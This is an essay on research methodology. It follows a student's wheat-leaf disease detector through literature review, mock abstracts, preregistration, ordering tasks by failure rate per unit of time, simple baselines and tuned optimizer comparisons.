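In a new area there may be only a few dozen papers, and a newcomer can read the important ones in a week. Many will be less reliable than papers in established areas, because fewer people have tried to repeat the results. Even a result that holds up, such as a reduction in the errors of sparse autoencoders, may not be useful. It's safer to treat a paper's main claim as a hypothesis and rerun a small version of the experiment before building on it. Textbooks stay useful longer than papers here. For example, the statistics for testing a classifier are decades old, and they still apply when the classifier works on a language model's internal activity.

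AI systems that search and summarize papers have made it easier to survey earlier work. Iaria and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the main difficulty in accessing leading research was picking it out from the millions of papers published each year. The leaf student can now describe her project to an AI model and get a list of similar projects, public datasets and reported scores the same afternoon. She has little excuse for not knowing about closely related earlier projects, but she should open any paper she plans to rely on. Even a clear summary can repeat a paper's mistakes, and it can't supply a trick that the paper left out.

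These tools could also make research more uniform. If thousands of students ask similar models where the gaps in a literature are, many will probably get similar answers. In a January 2026 study of 41 million papers, described in FQxI's *Risky Business*, James Evans and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't, and that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The comparison doesn't isolate literature search, and the scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive. Still, the findings are a reason for the student to write down her own ideas before she asks a model for some.

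### An order for the first week

She can get most of the benefit of both approaches by thinking first and reading soon after. On the first day she holds back the data from one farm, trains her ordinary network on the other two and studies what it gets wrong. Then she writes down two or three ways to improve it. If a real attempt would take more than a day or two, she can do this step on paper.

Before looking anything up, she writes down her predictions of what accuracy the best existing method reaches on unfamiliar farms, which of her ideas others have tried, and whether those worked. Written predictions are harder to adjust in hindsight, and she learns from the wrong ones what she doesn't understand.

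She then spends two or three days reading. She asks an AI model and, if she can, someone who works on plant disease for the closest existing work. She skims perhaps twenty papers the way Perez does and reads the two or three closest in full. She starts reimplementing the strongest method, which will give her a baseline and test her understanding.

At the end of the week she compares what she found with what she predicted. If a paper reports that one of her ideas failed, she checks whether the reason applies to her photographs. If nobody seems to have tried an idea, she asks an expert whether anyone has, since researchers often don't publish failures. She can stop reading for the project once new papers no longer change her next experiment, and still spend a few hours a week on a textbook.

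Researchers should read before their first attempt if the field is old and well tested or if the attempt is expensive, such as a training run that will use a student's whole computing budget.

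## Writing the abstract before running the experiments

By the end of her first week, the leaf student hypothesizes that the network mistakes yellow evening light for disease. Several researchers would have her write part of the paper, with blanks for the results, before she starts training networks to test this.

### Forms the draft can take

Peyton Jones (2015), in *How to write a great research paper*, recommends writing the paper before doing the research, the reverse of what most people do. Writing, he argues, forces researchers to be clear, shows them what they don't yet understand and gives other people something to criticise. He begins with the list of contributions and wants each one to be refutable. "We have used WizWoz in practice" (WizWoz is his made-up system) is too vague to be wrong, but readers can check a claim that a program built with it is half the length of the Java version.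 The rest of the paper has to supply evidence for each item on the list.

Ting (2023), in *Writing a paper is like writing a proof*, suggests writing a "fantasy paper", with a title, a rationale and sketches of the figures, before collecting any data. For each figure, the researcher writes one sentence each on what they asked, what they did, what they found and what it means. Ting warns that people who wait until their results are "finished" usually discover that they never ran some control analyses.

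Michael Gleicher's *Pre-Paper Talks* recommends drafting the paper as slides, partly because a colleague can check slides quickly. This is a variant of his usual exercise of writing the paper as a sentence, then a paragraph, then a page. Jimmy Lin's guide, *Writing a research paper with me*, has students set up the results tables early and fill them in as experiments finish. This makes a missing comparison easier to notice, because the table has a row for the baseline that no planned run will fill.

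In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) says he often starts by writing the conclusion, imagining that every experiment has turned out exactly as he wants. If he can only repeat the results in it, he drops the project.

Some guides leave the abstract until late. The MIT Communication Lab's *Paper writing checklist* (2022) puts listing the claims and their evidence among the early tasks, and the abstract among the later ones. *Three-phase Paper Writing* (2017) also recommends an early outline but leaves the abstract until the paper is almost finished, when the work is easier to summarise. Both refer to the final abstract that readers will see. A mock abstract is for planning, and the student should expect to throw most of it away.

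### A mock abstract for the leaf project

Carlini found that most of his own abstracts follow a pattern: the topic, the problem, the method and the result in either order, and why it matters. The student writes hers along those lines:

> Neural networks can find rust in photographs of wheat leaves, but they raise more false alarms on farms that weren't in their training data. We show that evening light causes many of these errors, because the networks mistake its yellow tint for disease. We trained a network on photographs from two farms and tested it on a third, where it raised false alarms on __% of healthy leaves photographed in the evening and __% of those photographed at midday. Randomly varying the tint of the training photographs cut the evening false-alarm rate to __%, and the network still found __% of diseased leaves. Growers can therefore get a reliable detector without collecting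 more photographs.

She then asks what each claim would need.

| Claim | Experiment it needs | Gap in her plan |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms on unfamiliar farms | Compare the third farm with unseen plants from the first two, then repeat with each farm held back in turn | She meant to hold back one farm, which might simply be a hard one |
| Evening light causes the errors | Tint midday photographs yellow and count the new false alarms | She meant to compare evening with midday, but those photographs may also differ in plant or camera |
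| Varying the tint helps | Train another network with random changes to something else, such as sharpness | Any added variety might help |
| Growers can get a reliable detector | A trial with growers on many farms | She can't run one, so the sentence has to go |

The blanks also help her plan the evaluation. A network can cut its false alarms just by labelling more leaves healthy, so she has to report how many diseased leaves it finds before and after the change. To fill in the evening figure, she needs to know when each photograph was taken. If the third farm supplied only 40 evening photographs of healthy leaves, one false alarm would move that figure by 2.5 percentage points. She can find all this out in an hour or two without training anything.

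Next she writes the abstract for a null result:

> We tested whether evening light causes false alarms on unfamiliar farms. The evening and midday rates differed by __ percentage points (95% interval __ to __), and tinting midday photographs yellow changed the network's answer on only __% of them. Varying the tint in training made no measurable difference. Yellow light explains at most a small share of these errors.

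She can write that last sentence only if the interval is narrow. If it ran from −10 to +12 points, the study would be inconclusive, so she would need more evening photographs before starting. She also has to check that her artificial tint is as strong as real evening light, because otherwise a null result may only mean that the tint was too weak.

The third abstract covers the opposite result:

> The network raised fewer false alarms in the evening (__%) than at midday (__%). Varying the tint of the training photographs reduced the share of diseased leaves it found from __% to __%. The network appears to rely on the colour of the rust itself, so training it to ignore colour removes a useful sign of disease.

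This is quite plausible, since rust is yellow to orange, and she might not have thought of it if she hadn't had to explain a bad outcome. She would need another experiment to test the explanation, such as running the network on grey versions of the photographs.

Each of the three abstracts should require different results. If she could write the hopeful one whatever numbers went in the blanks, her experiment wouldn't test the hypothesis. Carlini's exercise covers only the best case, which suits someone who starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. A student with one project should care just as much whether anyone would want to read the other two abstracts.

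### How a draft can bias the work

Once she has written the story, she will more easily see the results as confirming it. She may spend a day hunting for a bug if the evening figure comes out low, but not check at all if it comes out high. Gleicher adds to this risk by telling people to assume the results are "awesome", although he also asks for slides on what could go wrong and what a hostile reviewer would object to. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda calls the temptation to ignore contradictory results one of the main traps in looking for a good narrative.

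She could also make the opposite mistake and rewrite the story to fit the results. Suppose evening light makes no difference. She sorts the errors by 20 other properties, finds that false alarms are more common when there is bare soil behind the leaf, and writes the paper as if she had set out to study soil. This is HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. If none of the 20 properties matters, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is

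1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

(assuming the tests are independent). A reader who believes that she tested only soil will think the chance was 5%.

Noticing the soil is fine, but the photographs that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it. The same is true of her original idea, which came from the sixty errors in her first test set. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) lists unintentional reuse of test data among the problems that have cast doubt on results in the field. She should leave those thousand photographs out of the new test or, preferably, take new ones on a fourth farm.

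Nanda wants stronger evidence for results found by exploring, and is sceptical of them unless p is below 0.001, where p is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of the findings with p at or below 0.005 held up, compared with 28% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05.

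### Registered reports and preregistration

Psychologists have more formal ways to guard against both mistakes. In preregistration, researchers file a dated plan before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also sends the question, methods and planned analysis to reviewers, and it accepts or rejects the paper before anyone knows the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

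They think a plausible explanation is that registered reports reduce publication bias (negative results going unpublished), false positives, or both. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel also names HARKing and p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result). The comparison can't show how much each contributes. Researchers also chose the format themselves, and they may choose it more often for hypotheses they doubt, such as a disputed finding they want to repeat, which could explain part of the gap. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists guess right 96% of the time. In *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, Haeffel (2022) argues that either all the theories are correct or the literature is biased, and that the results of large replication projects point to bias.

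This is weaker support for mock abstracts than it may seem, because a journal that has already agreed to publish removes much of the incentive to find a positive result, while a student with a private draft still has it. But the 44% is a good reason to write the null abstract as carefully as the hopeful one.

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. *The pre-registration experiment* describes a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for which authors submitted papers without experimental results. Reviewers judged the argument and the experimental plan, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the site of the 2021 workshop, explains that when papers include results, reviewers may favour small gains on benchmarks and reject good ideas too early. Authors may also add unrelated improvements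 to beat the best existing score, which makes it hard to judge the main idea.

The 2020 workshop led to 23 full papers, according to PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), and the 2021 workshop accepted 10 proposals. The organisers called the 2020 pilot successful in the NeurIPS announcement of the 2021 workshop. They hoped for "a healthy mix of positive and negative results", but their proceedings don't report how many hypotheses held up, so there is no machine learning counterpart to the 96% and 44%. The workshops showed that some authors will commit to a plan in public and carry it out. However, authors in 2021 waited about five weeks for a decision on their proposals, which is a long time for someone whose experiments take a day.

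### When to draft, and how to keep the versions

People disagree about when to start writing. Peyton Jones would start before the research, and *When should you stop doing science and start writing a paper?* (2013) says to start with the first result. In his advice on papers, Nanda assumes that most of the research is done and tells people to begin by listing what they have learned.

Whether writing the abstract first helps depends on how much the researcher already knows. During what Nanda calls the exploration stage, a draft can commit a researcher to a question before she has seen enough to choose one. Nanda also warns that people who aim for a conference paper from the start may pick questions because the results will look good. Ting partly disagrees, and tells people who don't know what they are doing to outline a fantasy paper anyway, to see if it helps them find the question. That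 seems reasonable for someone who is stuck, if she outlines several and doesn't commit to any.

A draft helps most when she moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis. Even then, an hour of drafting makes more sense before a week of training runs than before a quick experiment. *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* recommends checking beliefs by experiment early. If she can tint a hundred midday photographs and run her existing network on them in ten minutes, she should do that without writing a draft first.

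She may then run only the experiments that fill in blanks. None of her three abstracts mentions soil, so she could finish all of them without looking at what is behind the leaves. Even a prediction that comes true can mislead. In one study of small networks, Nanda used a branch of algebra called representation theory to work out which algorithm they would learn, before he and his colleagues had the key evidence. He felt very confident, but later work found that the networks were doing something else that also involved representation theory. He advises thinking hard about explanations one may have missed, asking other people, and eventually accepting that something may still be missing. The student can keep a list of other explanations under her draft and add to it after each result. She could also show the errors to someone who hasn't read the draft and ask what they notice.

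She should save the first version before the first run, send a copy to her supervisor and never overwrite it. Later versions need only a date, the change and what she had seen by then:

- 3 March, no results yet. Claim: evening light causes false alarms. Main number: the evening rate minus the midday rate, on photographs I haven't looked at.
- 10 March, after the first run. The rates are about equal. Many false alarms have bare soil in the background. New claim, made after seeing the data: soil causes them.
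- 12 March, before the second run. Will test the soil claim on 300 new photographs.

She can then report in the paper that her first hypothesis failed, that she got the second from looking at the errors, and how that second hypothesis did on the new photographs. The open-science group FORRT sees nothing wrong in principle with departing from a plan, as long as researchers list and discuss every change and show how it affected the results.

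## Ordering the work so that failures show early

The leaf student has her three abstracts and now has to decide what to do first. To get a detector that works on unfamiliar farms, she has to do three things. One is to check her metric by asking a second agronomist to relabel some photographs, because a false-alarm rate means little if experts disagree about which leaves are diseased. Another is to find a method that cuts false alarms, such as varying the tint of the training photographs. She also has to photograph and label leaves on a fourth farm for the final test. If any of these fails, the project as planned fails too.

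People often advise taking the riskiest part first. That is roughly right, but it ignores how long each part takes.

### From easiest first to most informative first

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt says he used to work through the parts of a project from easiest to hardest, because the easy parts felt like a warm-up. But when he reached the hard part, he would often hit an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan, which made most of the earlier work useless. For instance, he might make sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, and then realise that it wasn't flexible enough for realistic uses.

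Going from hardest to easiest is better than the reverse, but a task can feel hard because it is likely to fail or because it takes a long time. Steinhardt compares a long, tricky calculation of a familiar kind with a short task the researcher has never tried. In one version, the calculation takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while the new task takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. If she starts with the new task, there is a 35% chance that it fails and she can skip the calculation, which saves 4.2 hours on average. Starting with the calculation saves only 12 minutes on average. Steinhardt concludes that researchers should start with the task that gives them the most information per unit of time.

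He measures this in two ways, which can disagree. In his main example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard task takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. His first method is to work out the expected time saved:

- Easy task first: 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes
- Hard task first: 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes

The easy task should therefore go first. If the hard task took only 2 hours, or the easy one had a 95% chance of success, starting with the easy task would save only 12 minutes, and the hard task should go first instead.

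For his second method, Steinhardt assumes that a failure can come to light at any moment, and is equally likely to do so in each minute that the work continues. If λ is this failure rate, a task lasting t minutes succeeds with probability p = e^(−λt), so

λ = −ln(p)/t

This gives about 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so now the hard task should go first.

The answers differ because the two methods make different assumptions about when the researcher learns of a failure. Under the first, she learns of it only at the end, so she always spends the full 240 minutes on the hard task. Under the second, she often discovers early that the task won't work, and spends 157 minutes on it on average. The easy task seldom fails, so its average falls only from 30 minutes to 28. The first method suits a training run that produces a score only at the end, and the second suits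 an attempted proof, which can break down at any step. In this example, the better order saves only 6 minutes out of about four hours under the first method, and less than 2 minutes out of nearly three hours under the second.

### The ordering rule

Sorting the tasks by a simple ratio gives the best order, so nobody needs to search through every possible order. Steinhardt thinks the first method becomes unmanageable with more than two tasks because K tasks can come in K! orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten tasks.

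Suppose that the tasks are independent, that all of them must succeed, and that each reveals a failure only at the end. Task 1 takes time t₁ and succeeds with probability p₁, and so on. The researcher reaches a task only if all the earlier ones have succeeded, so the expected time is

T = t₁ + p₁t₂ + p₁p₂t₃ + …

Now swap two neighbouring tasks, A and B. The swap doesn't affect the tasks before them. It doesn't affect the later ones either, because she continues only if both A and B succeed, and the probability of that is the same in either order. So it is enough to compare the time she expects to spend on the pair once she reaches it:

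A then B: t_A + p_A t_B

B then A: t_B + p_B t_A

The first is smaller when

(1 − p_A)/t_A > (1 − p_B)/t_B

Tasks with a higher failure probability per unit of time should go first. Any list not sorted this way has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair shortens the expected time. Repeated swaps lead to the sorted list, so no other order has a shorter expected time.

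The same proof covers Steinhardt's second method if t is the time the researcher expects to spend on a task, allowing for the chance that she stops early. With a constant failure rate λ, that time is (1 − p)/λ, so the ratio (1 − p)/t is λ. His two methods are the same rule with different assumptions about when a failure shows.

The rule comes from operations research and is much older than Steinhardt's essay. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, recounts that Price formally stated the "least-cost testing sequence" problem in 1959. Price considered inspectors who reject an item as soon as it fails one test, and proposed comparing every possible order of the tests. Mitten then proved that the inspectors could instead divide each test's cost by its chance of rejecting the item, and start with the smallest result. Agnetis, Hermans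 and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, date Mitten's proof to 1960 and report that Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) independently found the same rule in other settings.

Grieshop also describes Miller's extension to army training, where recruits could repeat a subject several times before the army dropped them. Miller's ratio uses the chance that a recruit ultimately fails and the expected total cost of the attempts. This version fits research better, since few people give up on a method after one try.

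The student estimates the following figures for her own project:

| Part | Working days | Chance of success | Failure probability per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric check | 1 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Method | 5 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Dataset from a fourth farm | 10 | 90% | 0.01 |

If she follows the order in the table, she should expect to work for

1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 9 days

The reverse order takes

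10 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 14.95 days

Working from the riskiest part to the safest takes her 9.5 days, only half a day more than the best order. The reverse order takes 14.5 days.

If everything works, the project takes her 16 days in any order. The order matters only if something fails, which has a 64% chance of happening. A failed project lasts about 5 days on average in the best order, compared with 14 in the reverse order.

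The order also affects whether the project is worth starting. In *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, Coolen, Wei and colleagues apply the rule to research and development, and advise abandoning a project immediately if even the best order has a negative expected profit. The student has a 36% chance of success and expects to spend 9 days on the work, so success must be worth at least 25 days of her time (9/0.36) to justify starting. In the reverse order, it would have to be worth more than 41 days. Finding failures early therefore makes it reasonable for her to try some ideas that will probably not work.

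### Cheap tests before the full work

She can do better still by using small tests to check whether each part is feasible before she tries to complete any of them. This is called de-risking, and Steinhardt normally de-risks every part as far as possible before carrying out the plan.

Suppose a researcher wants to assemble a large dataset and train a model on it. She can't train without data, and preparing the dataset may take longer than anything else. Steinhardt suggests first downloading a few thousand examples, looking at several by hand and computing some summary statistics. If the data are unsuitable, she can move on to another dataset, and she can rule out four unsuitable datasets this way much sooner than if she had prepared each one in full.

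The leaf student could give her method a rough one-day trial by tinting some of the photographs she already has and training a small network on them. Suppose the trial has a 40% chance of exposing a hopeless method and never rejects a good one. If she does it first, the expected length of the project falls from 9 days to 8, although a successful project now takes 17 days instead of 16. The trial is worth doing if it takes less time than the task it might save her, multiplied by the chance of saving it. A one-day trial of a five-day method needs more than a one-in-five chance of ruling the method out.

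A ceiling is an upper bound on performance. Steinhardt imagines a system with three interacting components, one of them difficult to build. To find the ceiling, the researcher can start with a fake version of that component that uses the test answers or other information that won't be available in practice. The student might be considering software that removes the yellow tint from evening photographs. Before writing it, she could correct 100 photographs by hand, using a midday photograph of each leaf as a guide. If the network still raises false alarms on 20% of the healthy leaves, as it did before, she has no reason to build the software. If the rate falls to 5%, she knows roughly how much the software could help her current network. A baseline provides the corresponding lower bound.

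Steinhardt warns against cheating on the component that is the main source of doubt. If the student mainly doubts that software can estimate the tint from a single photograph, she won't learn whether it can by correcting the photographs by hand. She should test the tint estimate and cheat on the rest.

Researchers can also begin with a brute-force version, which is slow but easy to write. If the phone app needs a small, fast network, the student can first run a large one on a server and see whether it is accurate enough. She can later compare the two networks' answers to find mistakes in the fast one. Starting with the slow version works well when making the program faster is tedious but routine, and when the slow version doesn't hold up the experiments.

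Perez's *Tips for empirical alignment research* gives a similar order for getting a language model to do something new. He starts by sending a model 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, and then adds examples of good answers to the prompt. Next he tries best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and another model picks the best. After that he trains the model further on examples. He leaves reinforcement learning until last because it takes more computing and more complicated code. Best-of-N sampling is a brute-force version of reinforcement learning, since it finds answers with high rewards without any training. If those answers are bad, something is wrong with the reward, and the researcher finds this out before starting a long training run.

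In mathematics, a counterexample can also show early that an approach will fail. Suppose you want to prove that A implies C by showing that A implies B and that B implies C. A single case where A holds and B doesn't rules out that route, even if A does imply C. Steinhardt also recommends running simulations to see whether a statement seems true before trying to prove it.

Researchers can seldom de-risk everything before building anything. Reid points out in *Managing risks in research* that they have to build part of a system before they have enough to look for flaws in, that they also need to make progress, and that they find it hard to abandon their own ideas. Reid therefore sets aside a limited number of days per month for reducing risk, in "risk sprints" of at most a week. During a sprint, Reid works as fast as possible and takes careful notes, without worrying about good software engineering.

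### Where the rule stops working

The probabilities are guesses. Steinhardt says he made up the numbers in his examples, and in practice he sorts tasks into a few broad bands of likely success. He is better at estimating time, with an average error of about 30% after practice, though some tasks take far longer than he estimates. He suggests writing down an estimate for each task and then logging how long it took.

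Rough guesses are often good enough, because tasks differ so much in length. Even if the student were certain that the fourth farm would fail, its ratio would only rise to 0.10, the same as the method's, so she never has a reason to do the farm before the method. The metric check should come before the method unless it is more than 90% likely to succeed. If its real chance of success were 95%, putting it first would add only a quarter of a day. Steinhardt expects sorting by failure rate to make people two to three times as efficient, but he gives no data. In the student's project, even the worst order takes only 1.7 times as long as the best.

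"Riskiest first" is the wrong rule when she needs only one of several alternatives to succeed. Coolen and colleagues show that she should then start with the alternative that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Suppose she can either vary the tint in training, which takes 1 day and has a 30% chance of working, or have farmers photograph a colour reference card beside each leaf, which takes 5 days to set up and has a 60% chance. She can expect to spend 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5 days if she tries the tint first, compared with 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.4 days if she starts with the card. A project often contains both kinds of choice, so she should look for an early failure among the parts that are all necessary and an early success among the different ways of doing one part.

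The proof also requires independence, and parts of a research project often fail together. If agronomists disagree about the labels, her metric is unreliable, and her method is also less likely to work because the network learned from those labels. Ünlüyurt (2025) reports in *Sequential testing problem* that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so no known fast procedure works in every case. The paper also describes a fast procedure whose expected cost is at most four times the minimum.

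Always choosing the test with the lowest ratio of cost to failure probability can work badly when tests share costs, even if they are independent. Harris, Nagarajan and Tan (2025), in *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs*, construct a case with n tests that cost 1 each if done separately, but never more than √n in total if done together. The rule does them one at a time. With 100 tests, this costs at least 50 on average, while doing them all at once costs 10. When the student drives to a farm, the checks she can do there share the cost of the trip. She should check the light, the amount of rust and the phone signal on the same visit, even if the rule puts one of those checks much later.

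A tight deadline changes the order too. In the model that Agnetis and colleagues use, all tests take the same time and scheduling doesn't affect what each one costs, so the only reason to run several at once is to meet a deadline. Otherwise, running them one at a time is cheaper, since an early failure may make the rest unnecessary. The student might start photographing the fourth farm early if the rust season is about to end.

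Useful tools don't fit the rule. A script that speeds up every later experiment may be almost certain to work, so its failure probability per day is close to zero and it comes last under the rule. Steinhardt finds such tools tricky to schedule. Building them early gives a longer benefit, but the researcher then has less idea of what the tools should do.

A research project also needn't end when one part fails. Steinhardt accepts that people usually want to know how interesting a problem they can solve, not just whether they can solve a particular one. If varying the tint fails, the student can still write the paper reporting the null result. She will need a sound metric whichever abstract turns out to be true, which is another reason to check the metric early.

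### What a failed experiment shows

Perez tells his collaborators that "every experiment is a win", because what matters is whether they are learning about the problem. He thinks this attitude is more accurate than hoping every experiment will succeed, and easier to sustain when many fail. But Steinhardt says that trying something and seeing it fail "gives little information by itself", since it may rule out only one of a thousand versions of an approach.

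They agree that researchers should value experiments for the information they provide. Under Perez's slogan, an experiment is a win only if somebody learns from it, but a beginner could easily use the slogan to excuse a badly designed experiment. Suppose the student varies the tint in training and the false-alarm rate stays the same. She has learned very little if she can't tell whether evening light is harmless, the tint was too weak or the program never applied it.

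Some made-up numbers illustrate how much the design matters. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that evening light is the cause, and that if it is, any one version of the tint training has a 10% chance of working. After one failure, her confidence should fall only to 47%. Suppose she instead corrects the colours by hand, which has a 95% chance of reducing false alarms if light is the cause and no chance otherwise. If that test fails, her confidence should fall to about 5%, and she would also have a reason to drop every other method that relies on fixing the colour.

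Steinhardt tries to rule out whole approaches. When something fails, he asks why, so that he can avoid other attempts that would fail for the same reason or find a way around the obstacle. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they all had the same flaw, though he had enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. He doesn't rule out an idea just because he feels it won't work, but he treats that feeling as a good reason to try to prove that it can't. If he fails to prove it, he often becomes more optimistic about the idea. He is also less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless the researchers can explain what went wrong.

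An uninformative experiment costs Perez little, because he can usually run another the same day. Steinhardt's warning matters more when each attempt takes weeks.

A run of failures can be a reason to return to an abandoned approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can work on existing approaches or spend resources developing new ones, without knowing which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is. The best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the difficulty were known, the best policy would never return to an abandoned approach.

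For example, suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A month's work on a sound approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. After a failed month on approach A, the chance that A is sound falls from 50% to 33%. If a month on approach B also fails, that chance rises to 38%, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and A's failure is then weaker evidence against A. So the student should keep the code and notes from anything she abandons, and record whether she found a reason it couldn't work or only ran out of patience.

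## Starting with the simplest baseline

Once the leaf student has checked her metric, she can start on the method. Karpathy and Perez would both start with something much simpler than a recent network trained with mirrored and tinted copies of her images. If a simple version fails, she has few places to look for the mistake. If it works, she can later use its score to judge whether a complicated version was worth building.

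### Checks with a model too simple to get wrong

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy first builds the full pipeline, from data to final score, with a tiny network or a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of the pixel values. He leaves out extras such as mirrored copies of the training images, since each extra could introduce a bug. Then he runs checks whose results he can predict.

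One is the loss before any training. For classification, the loss on an example is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An untrained network should give every class about the same probability, so with ten classes the loss should start near

−ln(1/10) ≈ 2.30

A starting loss of 6.91 equals −ln(1/1000), so the programmer has probably copied a network built for 1,000 classes and forgotten to replace its last layer. A starting loss of 15 means that the network gives high probability to wrong classes before any training, perhaps because the last layer's starting values are too large.

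The student has two classes, which gives 0.69. But only a tenth of her leaves are diseased, so Karpathy would set the last layer to predict disease with a probability of 0.1 from the start. The expected loss is then

−0.1 × ln(0.1) − 0.9 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.33

Without this adjustment, the loss falls steeply at first while the network learns only that most leaves are healthy.

As another check, Karpathy trains the network with every input replaced by zeros. The student's network should then reach a loss of about 0.33 and an accuracy of 90%, like the program that always answers "healthy". Trained on real photographs, it should do clearly better on leaves it hasn't seen. If it doesn't, it is learning nothing useful from the photographs, perhaps because the code shuffled them and their labels separately.

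He also trains on a single batch, with as few as two examples, until the loss is close to zero. A large enough network can memorise two examples, so a loss that gets stuck above zero suggests a bug. This check would miss the shuffled labels, because a network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones.

Neither check would catch a leak of the answer into the input, which makes a model look better than it is. For text, Karpathy uses gradients to confirm that the model predicts each word only from the words before it. He uses the same technique to check that one example in a batch can't affect the output for another.

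After these checks, he copies a standard network from the most closely related paper and then adds complications one at a time, confirming that each brings the improvement he expected. If the student adds mirrored copies and varied tints at the same time and gains two points, one change may have added three points and the other subtracted one.

### Perez's sequence for language models

Perez applies the same principle to getting a language model to do something new. In *Tips for empirical alignment research*, he lays out a sequence of methods, from a chat prompt to reinforcement learning, in which each method is a baseline for the next. He tells people to skip a step only for a very strong reason. Each step also helps researchers understand why the task is hard.

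| Method | What a good result shows | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt, rewritten to prevent the mistakes seen in earlier replies | No training is necessary | Instructions alone may not be enough |
| One to ten model answers in the prompt, then as many labelled examples as fit | The model could do the task but needed to see what was wanted | The model may lack the ability, or rarely use it |
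| Best-of-N sampling | The model can produce good answers, and the scorer can recognise them | Good answers are too rare, or the scorer picks bad ones |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on examples | The model can learn the task by imitation | The examples or the training settings are poor |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice against a reward adds something | The reward, the code or the settings may be wrong |

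Perez considers sampling 8 answers "alright" and 100 "great". If one answer in twenty is good, 8 samples will include at least one good answer 34% of the time, and 100 samples will 99% of the time. If a researcher reads 100 samples and finds no good ones, reinforcement learning will have very little to reward.

When fine-tuning, Perez checks that the loss on test examples falls below the value for random guessing, which is −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69 for two possible answers. He also checks accuracy, because it can improve while the test loss gets worse if the model is much too confident in its wrong answers.

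He also says that best-of-N sampling often gets at least as much reward as reinforcement learning. His example is WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to teach models to reason, so a best-of-N score may not be the highest that reinforcement learning can reach.

The leaf student can take the same first step by sending a hundred photographs to a general AI model that accepts images and asking which leaves have rust. If the model does as well as her own network on photographs from an unfamiliar farm, she needs another reason to build the network, such as needing an app that works offline.

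### Optimizers and the under-tuned baseline

A method can appear to be an advance just because its inventors compared it with a badly tuned baseline. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested methods for training networks to recognize which images are similar. Papers on these methods had reported large advances over four years, but the improvements were marginal when the methods were compared under equal conditions.

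A more recent case concerns optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a network's parameters (its connection strengths). Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. The inventors of newer optimizers have often claimed to reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues traced much of this speedup to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, Wen, Hall and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the newer optimizers.

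They then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in the same way. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. To measure an optimizer's speedup over AdamW, they estimated how much training text AdamW would need to reach that optimizer's final loss, and divided this by the amount that optimizer had used.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and Soap, which adjust a whole table of connection strengths together rather than each number separately. They were about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the speedup no longer improved the models' abilities. The AdamW model averaged 67.15% across ten tests, and the Muon model averaged 66.98%. Soap's inventors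 were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the decline with size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they argue that it comes from poor settings for the new optimizers. Tuning large models thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers extrapolate settings from small ones, and a rule that works for AdamW may not work for Muon. With their own rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the connection strengths at every step), they found a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged as models grew, the speedup quickly disappeared.

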